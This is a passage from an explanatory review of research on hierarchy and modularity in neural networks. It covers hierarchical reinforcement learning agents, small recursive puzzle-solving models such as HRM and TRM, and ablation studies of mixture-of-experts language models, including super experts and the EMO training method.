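Nachum and colleagues first varied how long each of the manager's decisions lasted, separately for learning and for exploration. For learning, any length above one step worked about equally well. For exploration, longer decisions tended to help on three of the four tasks, but the agents made some progress even with one-step decisions. Decision length therefore did not explain the whole gap.

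They then trained a flat "shadow" agent that drew 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. If the hierarchy made learning easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind despite the good data. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, as long as each update added up the rewards from three steps instead of one. A flat agent with only its own experience still did poorly with this change.

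This left exploration as the likely cause, so they gave flat agents two new ways to explore, neither of which uses a manager. In "Explore & Exploit", one policy learns the task and another learns to reach random positions, and the system picks between them at random every few steps. In "Switching Ensemble", five policies all learn the task and take turns at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the block maze, and Switching Ensemble on the task with the obstacle.

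These results are evidence against the value of a manager more than against the value of modules with their own objectives. Explore & Exploit keeps a policy rewarded only for reaching positions, like the worker in HIRO. When Nachum and colleagues merged the separate policies into one network with several outputs, performance was consistently worse, especially for HIRO and Explore & Exploit. In these tasks, having separate networks that explored in different ways helped, but whether one of them set goals for the others mattered much less.

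### The cost of finishing a subtask

Sticking with a subtask helps an agent explore, but it can hurt once the agent knows the task. Suppose a robot sets out for one door and slips, so that another door is now closer. If it has to finish its subtask, it still walks to the first door. Liu and Jing (2026) call this loss *execution suboptimality* in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. It can occur even if the manager makes the best choice whenever it is allowed to choose. That distinguishes it from the loss in recursively optimal policies, where a subtask ignores what happens after it ends.

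Commitment also affects what the manager learns. A manager trained on the assumption that every subtask runs to its end will avoid a shortcut that is good only if the robot can change course halfway. It will still avoid the shortcut if engineers later let the robot change course. Liu and Jing call this *policy suboptimality*.

They measured both losses exactly in a small grid where some moves have random results. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal.

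| What the manager learned to do | Used with commitment | Used with a new choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| Choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first manager choose a subtask at every step saves one step, and retraining it to choose that way saves three more, so most of the extra steps came from how it was trained. But the retrained manager does worst of all if it has to finish each subtask before choosing another. An engineer therefore needs to know how the system will run before deciding how to train it.

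Liu and Jing recommend committing to subtasks while collecting experience, but learning the values that would apply if the manager could choose again at every step. They tested this in a grid of four rooms, with four or eight learned options and two kinds of random disturbance at three strengths. In all 12 combinations, choosing again at every step shortened the average route, and learning values for that way of choosing shortened it further. With eight options and a one-in-three chance that a move sent the agent to a random cell, the average fell from 131 steps to 105 and then to 69. With small slips at the same rate, it fell from 29 to 23 and then to 17. In the two settings they plotted in detail, agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse, which fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that commitment helps exploration.

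The gains were less consistent in simulated robots. Without retraining, choosing again at every step raised the success rate from 49% to 72% on one task with a four-legged robot, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points on three other tasks. On a running task, retraining improved the average score by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, and both gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

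In theory, if a manager has learned the best policy for committing to subtasks, choosing again at every step is at least as good as committing in any two-level hierarchy. This guarantee doesn't extend to deeper hierarchies, where choosing again can be worse because a module in the middle may be maximising a different reward from the module above it.

### Slow and fast modules in one network

Some networks have levels but no subgoal rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a puzzle-solving network, HRM, with a fast module $L$ and a slow module $H$. Each keeps a state, which is a list of numbers that it updates repeatedly. With $\tilde{x}$ for the encoded puzzle, the updates are

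$$z_L^i = f_L(z_L^{i-1}, z_H^{i-1}, \tilde{x}), \qquad z_H^i = f_H(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^i) \text{ every } T \text{ steps.}$$

The slow state stays fixed between its updates. The network produces its answer from the slow state, and one error signal trains both modules. The slow module guides the fast one by changing its input, but the fast module has no score of its own.

Networks that apply the same step repeatedly often settle into a fixed state, after which further steps change nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that each slow update gives the fast module a new problem to work on, so its steps remain useful. An outer loop runs the whole procedure up to 16 times, starting each pass from the states the previous one reached. Training corrects the network after every pass.

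With 27 million parameters, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. Wang and colleagues attributed HRM's score to its two-level design, which they compared to the brain.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize confirmed that HRM was impressive for its size, scoring 32% on hidden puzzles, but found that the hierarchy contributed little to this result. ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with the same number of parameters. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and it matched HRM when the outer loop ran only once. The outer loop mattered far more than the hierarchy. Allowing one refinement during training added 13 points, and eight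 passes doubled the score of a single pass.

Much of the remaining score came from the training data. HRM's training set included the example grids from the puzzles it would later face, though not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, dropping 560 other tasks, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module, enlarged the fast one to eight layers, and got similar performance.

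### From two modules to one

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in which one two-layer network performs both updates. Trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Undoing individual design choices showed which ones contributed to TRM's performance.

| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
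|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for the two updates | 82.4 |
| Seven states | 77.6 |
| One state | 71.9 |
| Error signal passes through the last two updates only | 56.5 |
| HRM | 55.0 |

Using separate networks made the results worse, and using a single state made them worse still. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the single-state result without appealing to a hierarchy. The slow state holds the current answer and the fast state holds the working, so a network with only one state has to store both in it. Restoring HRM's shortcut of sending the error signal back through only the last two updates caused the largest drop, and alone removed nearly all of TRM's advantage.

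Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, then managed to remove the second state as well. They update a single state by

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(s + x),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. Each number in the state has its own rate $a$, between 1 and 1/49. A number with a rate of 1 holds only the latest output, while one with a rate of 1/49 averages over many outputs. The network reads its answer from the slower half of the numbers.

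This single-state model solved 91.2% of the Sudokus at the end of training, using the same number of parameters and network calls as TRM. TRM solved 88.3% at its best point but fell to 77.3% by the end. The single-state model solved only 55.0% with no averaging, and 81.9% with the same averaging rate for every number in its state. On mazes, the two models' best results were about equal. So keeping fast and slow information apart helps, but it doesn't require two modules or nested loops.

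Whether separate modules help depends on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with equal numbers of parameters. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting patterns in the Game of Life. The two performed almost equally on an arithmetic task.

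### What a fair comparison must match

A fair comparison of these networks must account for computation as well as parameter count, because they use the same parameters repeatedly. In each pass of the outer loop, HRM runs 2 cycles of 3 updates through 4 layers, or 24 layers in total. TRM runs 3 cycles of 7 updates through 2 layers, or 42 in total. On Sudoku, TRM has less than a fifth of HRM's parameters but does more steps in sequence. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested whether these extra steps explained TRM's better result, and a 20-layer version still solved 81.9%, compared with 55.0% for HRM with 24 layers. In ARC Prize's comparison, however, HRM used more computation than the transformer that replaced it, which may explain some of HRM's 5-point advantage.

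The number of refinement passes can matter even more. With no change to its weights, Glass and colleagues' model solved 85.1% of Sudokus with 8 passes, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. Anyone comparing models that use different numbers of passes could mistake this gain for an effect of architecture. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 predictions for each puzzle also raised TRM's score, by 10.75 percentage points.

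Training details can also affect results more than the design does. In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' arithmetic task, two setups passed the error signal through the same number of updates but at different places in the loops. With a single run of each, one solved 71.2% of problems with answers outside the training range, and the other 17.9%. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's code had rotated and reflected the training mazes without recomputing which of several equally short paths counted as correct. Once they fixed this, TRM solved 94.5% of mazes, up from the published 85.3%.

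The most striking result in favour of hierarchy, from Sang-Il Han's *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026), has this kind of problem. Han trained two language models of about 1.2 billion parameters, one with fast and slow modules and one that applied a single block repeatedly. The two-speed model reached a perplexity of about 65, while the flat one stayed near 2,000 in all five runs. Han concludes that hierarchy is what makes reusing the same weights effective. But the two-speed model also had a gate that kept part of the old state at each update, which the flat model lacked. The averaging in Glass and colleagues' model has a similar effect, and their flat network also failed without it. A better test would compare the two-speed model with a flat one that has the same gate.

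### When the hierarchy deserves the credit

A network trained with two levels can depend on them heavily, even if a flat network could have learned the task just as well. *Mimir* (2026) changed the number of updates in a trained language model with fast and slow modules. Accuracy fell gradually when the number of fast updates changed, but the model broke down when the number of slow updates changed, even if the total number of updates stayed the same. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's two modules behave in separable ways and that its slow state holds most of the information about the Sudoku solution. This makes HRM easier to inspect, but networks with a single state also improved their Sudoku answers step by step.

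Researchers can credit a gain to the hierarchy itself only if a flat system still does worse with equally good exploration, the same computation and an equally good training method. Few of the gains meet this condition. In the robot tasks, most of the benefit came from exploration that agents without a manager could also do. In the puzzle networks, the benefit came mainly from repeated refinement, a longer path for the error signal and separating fast from slow information.

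Hierarchy may be more useful when a system has to adapt to new conditions, which Nachum and colleagues did not test. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained agents that repeated every action four times, then retrained them to choose a new action each time. The hierarchical agent benefited from its earlier training in every game they tried, while the flat agent benefited only in Ms. Pac-Man. They suggest that what the manager has learned about where to go remains useful when the worker's actions change. However, they transferred the manager and the worker together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the manager.

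## What experts do in trained mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models are very large flat arrangements, and open ones have grown quickly. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has trillions. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) describes an increase from a handful of experts per layer to nearly 900. Researchers disagree about whether these experts are modules with their own jobs, partly because some researchers observe which experts run, while others switch experts off.

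### From router scores to output

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers called its *hidden state*, $h$. In an ordinary or "dense" model, a single feedforward network in each layer processes every hidden state. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with $N$ experts and a router.

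The router is a table of learned numbers, $P$, with one row for each expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives each expert a score, $g = Ph$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{g_j}}$$

The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest weights. If $S$ is the set of those experts and $f_i$ is the function that expert $i$ computes, the output is

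$$y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(h).$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and $-1$ for a token. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. With $k = 2$, experts 1 and 2 run, and the output is $0.644 f_1(h) + 0.237 f_2(h)$. Some models rescale the two remaining weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.731 and 0.269.

Experts 3 and 4 do no computation for this token, and that saving is the reason for the design. Cohere's Command A+ model has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion for each token. Some models also have *shared experts*, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. For example, Qwen1.5-MoE runs four of its 60 ordinary experts for each token, plus one shared expert.

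All the experts learn from the governing objective of predicting the next token, so a name like "the Arabic experts" is a description somebody applied after training.

### Balancing the load

Developers usually discourage collapse by adding a load-balancing term to the training loss. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\bar{w}_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

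Here $\bar{w}_i$ is expert $i$'s average weight over a batch of tokens. If every token in the batch had the weights from the example, the loss would be about 0.23. If half the tokens instead had the same scores in reverse order, the average weights would be 0.338, 0.162, 0.162 and 0.338. The loss would fall to about 0.03, even though every token would still strongly favour one expert.

A router that ignored the text and gave all four experts equal weight would have a balancing loss of zero, so this loss rewards efficient use of the parameters rather than a meaningful division of work. Developers multiply it by a small number, 0.01 for OLMoE and 0.001 for Qwen1.5-MoE, so that prediction still dominates.

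Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models lose any specialisation by topic when developers balance the load across experts over small batches. If a batch contains only legal text, balancing spreads that text evenly across the experts, so none can specialise in law. In a large mixed batch, some experts can handle mainly legal tokens while the overall load stays even.

### Neurons inside experts

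Experiments with synthetic data have shown that experts specialise when the data falls into clear clusters, but *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) reports that specialisation is still difficult to measure on real text. One approach starts with the neurons inside each expert. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether experts have fewer such neurons than dense networks. They used 12 language models and 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, code, ordinary text and the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from the activity of between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model has probably dedicated that neuron to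 the concept.

A single neuron in an expert was often nearly as good as a larger group, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, had cleaner neurons than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also tended to do better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs 25%.

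Part of this gap may come from the method. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting, as they acknowledge. They also used the best expert for each concept, which in OLMoE meant choosing from 1,024 candidates (64 experts in each of 16 layers), whereas a dense model has only one candidate per layer. The best of 1,024 will tend to score higher even if the typical expert is no cleaner.

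There is also evidence that neurons in dense models are cleaner than researchers had believed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% more have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Dense and MoE models seemed "roughly similar". If so, running only a few experts at a time is not what makes neurons interpretable. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that neurons are predictable and have concise descriptions.

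Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and what one counts as a single job. The blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the often-quoted jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has a different worry, according to Hindustan Times, that people may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they have the complete picture.

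An expert whose neurons each have one clear function is not necessarily a module, because those functions could be unrelated to one another.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues therefore looked at whole experts as well, in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5. They measured an expert's influence on a token by multiplying the size of its output by its router weight. A language model read the 20 passages where the expert had the most influence, along with the words it promoted there, and wrote a one-sentence description of what the expert does. Another language model then read ten passages on which that expert was active and ten on which other experts in the same layer were active, and judged which ones fitted the description. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5.

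The experts' tasks were often very narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine". A third completes the rules of role-playing games, linking "DR" to "Damage Reduction". An expert in Qwen3 handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or in surface patterns of words. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts do small tasks, which may or may not belong to one subject.

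They also tested for this pattern quantitatively by sorting the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measuring how far the words each expert promoted departed from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, as one would expect of experts with narrow tasks. But finer clusters tend to increase such a measure for any expert, so the sharp rise in the late layers is more informative than the gap itself.

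New sentences written for 30 OLMoE experts tested whether the descriptions predict behaviour. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should run at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the chosen expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word, out of 64 experts in its layer. This test is easy to pass because OLMoE runs only eight experts for each token, so any expert that ran and made the word more likely would qualify. On sentences written for other experts, the chosen expert was inactive 80% of the time, while random routing would leave it inactive at any single token 88% of the time. The result is informative mainly because experts ran consistently on the sentences written for them and were often the largest contributor to the target word.

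This test calculated each expert's contribution without removing anything, whereas *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the effect of switching off the expert with the highest weight in one layer at a time. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. So a single expert can have a large effect of the kind its label suggests. This drop alone doesn't show that the effect is selective, because removing the same expert could affect other text just as much.

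### Routing and geometry

Wang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of why certain experts run on certain text. Because the router only multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table, the scores of two tokens can differ only as far as their hidden states do:

$$\|g_1 - g_2\| = \|P(h_1 - h_2)\| \leq \|P\| \, \|h_1 - h_2\|$$

Two tokens with nearly identical hidden states must get nearly identical scores, and will usually go to the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter limit on how much the scores can differ, which gives more weight to the directions in which real hidden states vary most, and confirm the pattern in five trained models. Tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores too.

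On this account, specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and the router's choices only reflect that arrangement. Mathematical text and general web text have different hidden states, so the router sends them to different experts, and a chart of expert use by subject looks like a division of labour. At a finer scale, people can no longer interpret the pattern of expert use.

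Wang and colleagues studied solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 competition mathematics problems, and recorded which experts handled 80% of the tokens in each solution. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, which is about as much as one model's solutions to two different problems and far less than one model's repeated solutions to the same problem. Expert use therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved. This result fits the narrow tasks that Herbst and colleagues describe, because a task such as closing a bracket depends on how the solution is written. It would be harder to explain if experts specialised in topics such as algebra.

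Expert use also changes when a model moves from processing a prompt to generating an answer. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b processed prompts, its later layers used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question as for an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by their use on a single paragraph. Prediction loss on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%, but the same removal did far more damage when the text included a generated answer. Someone who studied only the prompts would have wrongly concluded that the other 20 experts in each layer were dispensable. Wang and colleagues did not find a comparable effect in a version of ERNIE-4.5, so it may depend on how gpt-oss produces its answers.

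Load balancing also affects what can be learned from routing. The hidden states in a passage often share a large component. If that component raised some experts' scores on every token, those experts would be overloaded. The balancing term therefore favours routers in which the shared component adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the weights unchanged. (Adding 5 to all four scores in the earlier example still gives 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.) Wang and colleagues found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load without a loss term. A balanced router's choices may therefore not reflect features of the whole passage, such as its subject.

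An expert can still have a stable function, because a linear router can send it a consistent type of token and the expert can learn to process those tokens consistently. But the geometric account undermines the inference from shared experts to shared meaning, since two texts can use the same experts without having anything in common that a person would recognise.

Experts given different roles can still learn overlapping representations, as Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* They studied models that combine different kinds of input, such as a film's poster and its plot summary. Some experts were meant to use information found in only one input, one to use what the inputs shared, and another to use what emerged from combining them. Penalising the overlap made explanations of the models' predictions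 more faithful, meaning that removing the supposedly important features changed the predictions more.

### Removing families of experts from Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* used ablation to look for modules in Command A+, which has 128 ordinary experts and one shared expert in each layer, and runs eight of the 128 for each token. The researchers ran labelled texts through the model and recorded how much the router used each expert. For each of six categories (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they picked a family of the 16 experts used most heavily relative to their normal use. They recorded each family and its predicted job before removing any experts, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the results.

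To remove a family, they set its router scores to minus infinity. The router then chose the next-best experts, so eight still ran for each token. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

- Removing it did more harm to its own category than removing 16 random experts. The threshold was the average harm from about ten random removals plus two standard deviations.
- The worst harm to any other category in the same group (languages or capabilities) was at most one third of the harm to its own.

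Harm is the increase in prediction loss, measured in nats. Removing the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, which multiplied the model's perplexity on that text by about six, from 8.2 to 49. The Arabic family passed because this increase exceeded the 0.64 threshold for random removals, and the largest increase for any other language, 0.43 for English, was less than a third of it (0.60).

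| Family removed | Harm to own category | Random threshold | One third of own harm | Worst harm elsewhere | Basic test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
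| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 | – | Fail | Fail |

The strict test used 95% confidence intervals. To pass, the lower bound of the harm from removing a family had to exceed the random threshold in the family's own category, and the upper bound of the worst harm elsewhere had to be less than one third of that lower bound. Only the Arabic family passed. The other families, except general reasoning, clearly mattered to their own categories, but removing them did too much harm elsewhere or the estimates were too uncertain.

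### Verdicts that change with the measurement

The same family could look like a module in one test and fail another. The Spanish family was selective on a standard set of translated passages. On the Wikipedia articles used for the main verdict, removing it damaged Arabic enough to put the Spanish family right at the limit. The main test used a compressed version of the model with less precise numbers. In the full-precision version, the Spanish family failed even the basic test, by 0.015, while the Arabic result hardly changed.

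The result for mathematics depended on whether the researchers measured likelihood or accuracy. The figures in the table are based on the probability the model assigned to correct solutions, and by that measure removing the family harmed general reasoning very little. When the model had to solve problems itself, removing the family lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 points on a general exam. The researchers suggest that mathematics and general reasoning share some mechanisms, which affect the score only when a task requires the model to reason.

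Code showed a different pattern. Removing the code family had no measurable effect on the share of programming problems the model solved, but it raised the loss on the text of coding problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematics text by 0.62 nats. These experts clearly process code, but it is uncertain whether the model needs them to write it.

The researchers think that languages separate more cleanly than skills because each language has its own script and vocabulary, whereas skills share computations. Their results support this only partly, since Chinese also has its own script and its family failed both tests. They acknowledge that they cannot say why Arabic is special, because only one module survived.

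The accuracy tests were small, with 25 mathematics problems, 60 programming problems and 80 general questions, so the 16-point drop in mathematics amounts to four problems. The loss measurements used 80 to 150 items in each category. The study examined only one model in depth. As a check, the researchers ran their routing analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B and found the separation between languages and tasks that earlier work had reported. The analysis can therefore detect separate families in routing, but the researchers had no model known to lack modules, so they could not test for false positives.

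The one-third rule is also open to question, because it doesn't subtract the damage that any removal would do. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, but by the study's own threshold, removing 16 random experts could raise it by up to 0.64. The Spanish family may therefore have failed more because Arabic is fragile in this model than because the two languages are specially linked. The researchers also seem to have removed the same expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer normally has no connection to expert 30 in the next, so choosing experts separately in each layer might have produced cleaner families. The result is good evidence that these six families are mostly not modules, but weaker evidence that Command A+ contains no other modules.

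### Redundant experts and super experts

The researchers also removed the experts that all the categories used heavily. Removing up to 32 of these experts lowered accuracy on the general exam by only about 11 percentage points, with no sudden collapse. Removing the 16 mathematics experts had lowered it by about as much.

In other models, removing a few experts is disastrous. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for experts that produce extremely large outputs. Of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, three, in three consecutive early layers, had peak outputs of 430 or more, while the next highest peak was 63.5. They call these *super experts*, and found between one and ten in each of four models.

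| Model and experts removed | Average score before | After removing super experts | After removing random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Mixtral, 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The averages for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cover different benchmarks from those for the other two models. Without its super experts, it solved none of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, down from 79%.

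Su and colleagues trace the damage to the model's attention mechanism, which decides how much each token draws on the others. Models tend to direct a large share of attention to a few tokens, called *attention sinks*, which often include the first token. The super experts produce the huge values that mark these tokens. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, these values disappeared and the attention sinks collapsed, which disrupted attention in later layers.

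Super experts are essential but not functionally specialised, because almost everything depends on them. They are also a clear case of hidden coupling, because the attention layers rely on an unusual property of a few experts' outputs that the layer's design does not reveal. Su and colleagues found the same super experts on every type of text they tried, and further training the models to follow instructions did not change which experts these were.

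The Command A+ result doesn't contradict this, because its researchers chose experts by how often the router used them, whereas Su and colleagues chose them by the size of their outputs. A rarely used expert can still be indispensable. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed the least-used experts first, and some of these turned out to be super experts. Two versions of a Qwen model collapsed when half of their experts were gone.

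### Usage as a guide to importance

Engineers often shrink MoE models by removing the experts with the lowest usage statistics, assuming these matter least. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tests that assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite for four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, its average weight when selected, the average size of its activity, and how much that activity varies.

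For each statistic, they took 200 positions in a text and ranked the experts that were running at each one. They removed the highest-ranked expert and measured the increase in loss, then put it back and did the same with the lowest-ranked. If the statistic tracked importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should have increased the loss more. They repeated this for five layers in each model, making 60 tests in all, and none showed a reliable difference. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and in some tests removing the lowest-ranked expert increased the loss more on average.

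The router's weight for a particular token is the most direct sign of how much the model is relying on an expert at that moment. When tested, it predicted the expert's importance only in the last layer of OLMoE, and the effect there was small.

Redundancy seems to explain much of this. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight experts running at a position in six of OLMoE's layers. Five of these layers were among the model's first ten, and in those, removing seven experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, equivalent to making the correct token about 8% less likely. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431. If nearly any removal in the earlier layers is harmless, nearly any method of choosing which experts to remove will appear to work. Engmann and colleagues conclude that this is why existing methods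 succeed.

Their audit changed one layer at one position at a time, so it doesn't show that a model could lose most of its experts everywhere at once. It would also have missed the super experts that Su and colleagues found in layers 3 and 4 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because it tested only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. Each test used 200 positions, so the audit could also have missed small effects.

Another reason for caution is that Engmann and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia text, a measure that can hide serious damage. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from DeepSeek-R1, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 3.33 to 5.18, an increase in loss of about 0.44 nats. The reduced model still predicted ordinary text fairly well but could no longer solve competition problems. Engineers who want to run only some of a model's experts therefore need to test the reduced model on the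 tasks it will do, including generating long answers. Alternatively, they can prepare the model for expert removal while training it, as EMO's designers did.

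## Language models trained to have separable modules

Engineers usually cannot delete most of the experts in a standard MoE model, because the model routes the tokens of a single text to many different experts. Several research groups have therefore changed how they train models so that parts can be removed with less effect on the rest.

Some of these researchers want to keep a small part of a model and run it alone, for example to answer mathematics questions on a computer that cannot hold the whole model. Others want to remove a part and lose only what it did, for example to publish a model with little knowledge of dangerous viruses. A model can allow one without the other. If it stores its knowledge of viruses twice, either copy may work alone, but deleting one does little to remove that knowledge.

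### One pool of experts per document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model whose experts form groups by subject, without subject labels. The tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, so during training they must all choose their experts from one shared pool, which can differ between documents.

Let $w_{t,i}$ be the router's weight for expert $i$ at token $t$, in a document of $T$ tokens. The pool $D$ contains the $d$ experts with the highest average weight over the document:

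$$D = \operatorname{Top}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{t,i}\right)$$

The router then ignores every expert outside the pool and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1:

$$\hat{w}_{t,i} = \frac{w_{t,i}}{\sum_{j \in D} w_{t,j}} \quad \text{for } i \in D$$

In the earlier routing example, four experts had weights of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 for a token, so experts 1 and 2 ran. If the router gives experts 2 and 3 the highest weights for the other tokens in the document, and the pool holds only those two, expert 1 is unavailable for this token despite having the highest weight. The weights become 0.731 for expert 2 and 0.269 for expert 3, and the error signal trains both to handle the token. Over many documents, the experts in a pool should learn everything their subject requires, including how to handle the punctuation and common words that a standard model often sends to separate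 experts.

Balancing the load over small batches discourages specialisation by topic in standard models, and in EMO it also conflicts with the pools. If a batch contains two documents with pools of 32 experts each, at most 64 of EMO's 127 ordinary experts can run. The balancing term then favours spreading each document's tokens over more experts than its pool allows. Wang and colleagues found that this conflict made training unstable, so they balanced the load over the documents on many processors at once, whose pools together cover all the experts.

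A model trained with one fixed pool size performed poorly when the researchers later kept a different number of experts, so they drew the size at random for each document, from 8 (the number of ordinary experts that run for each token) to 127. A pool of 127 imposes no restriction, while a pool of 8 makes every token in the document use the same eight experts.

### What EMO keeps and what it costs

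EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, and trained a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. To cut either model down to one subject, they ran a few sample questions through it, ranked the experts in each layer by their average router weight, and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. Five examples were enough to make a good choice of experts.

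The researchers tested the reduced models subject by subject on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on a harder version called MMLU-Pro. EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy with 25% of its experts and about 3 with 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. A more elaborate way of choosing experts helped the standard model a little, but its accuracy still fell steeply, so the training seems to matter much more than the selection. In a shorter training run of 130 billion tokens, EMO subsets of 32 and 8 experts matched or beat models trained from scratch that used the same amount of memory.

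Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens by which experts processed them. EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions and definite articles.

Wang and colleagues describe the full EMO model as matching the standard one, but it scored lower on four of the five test suites.

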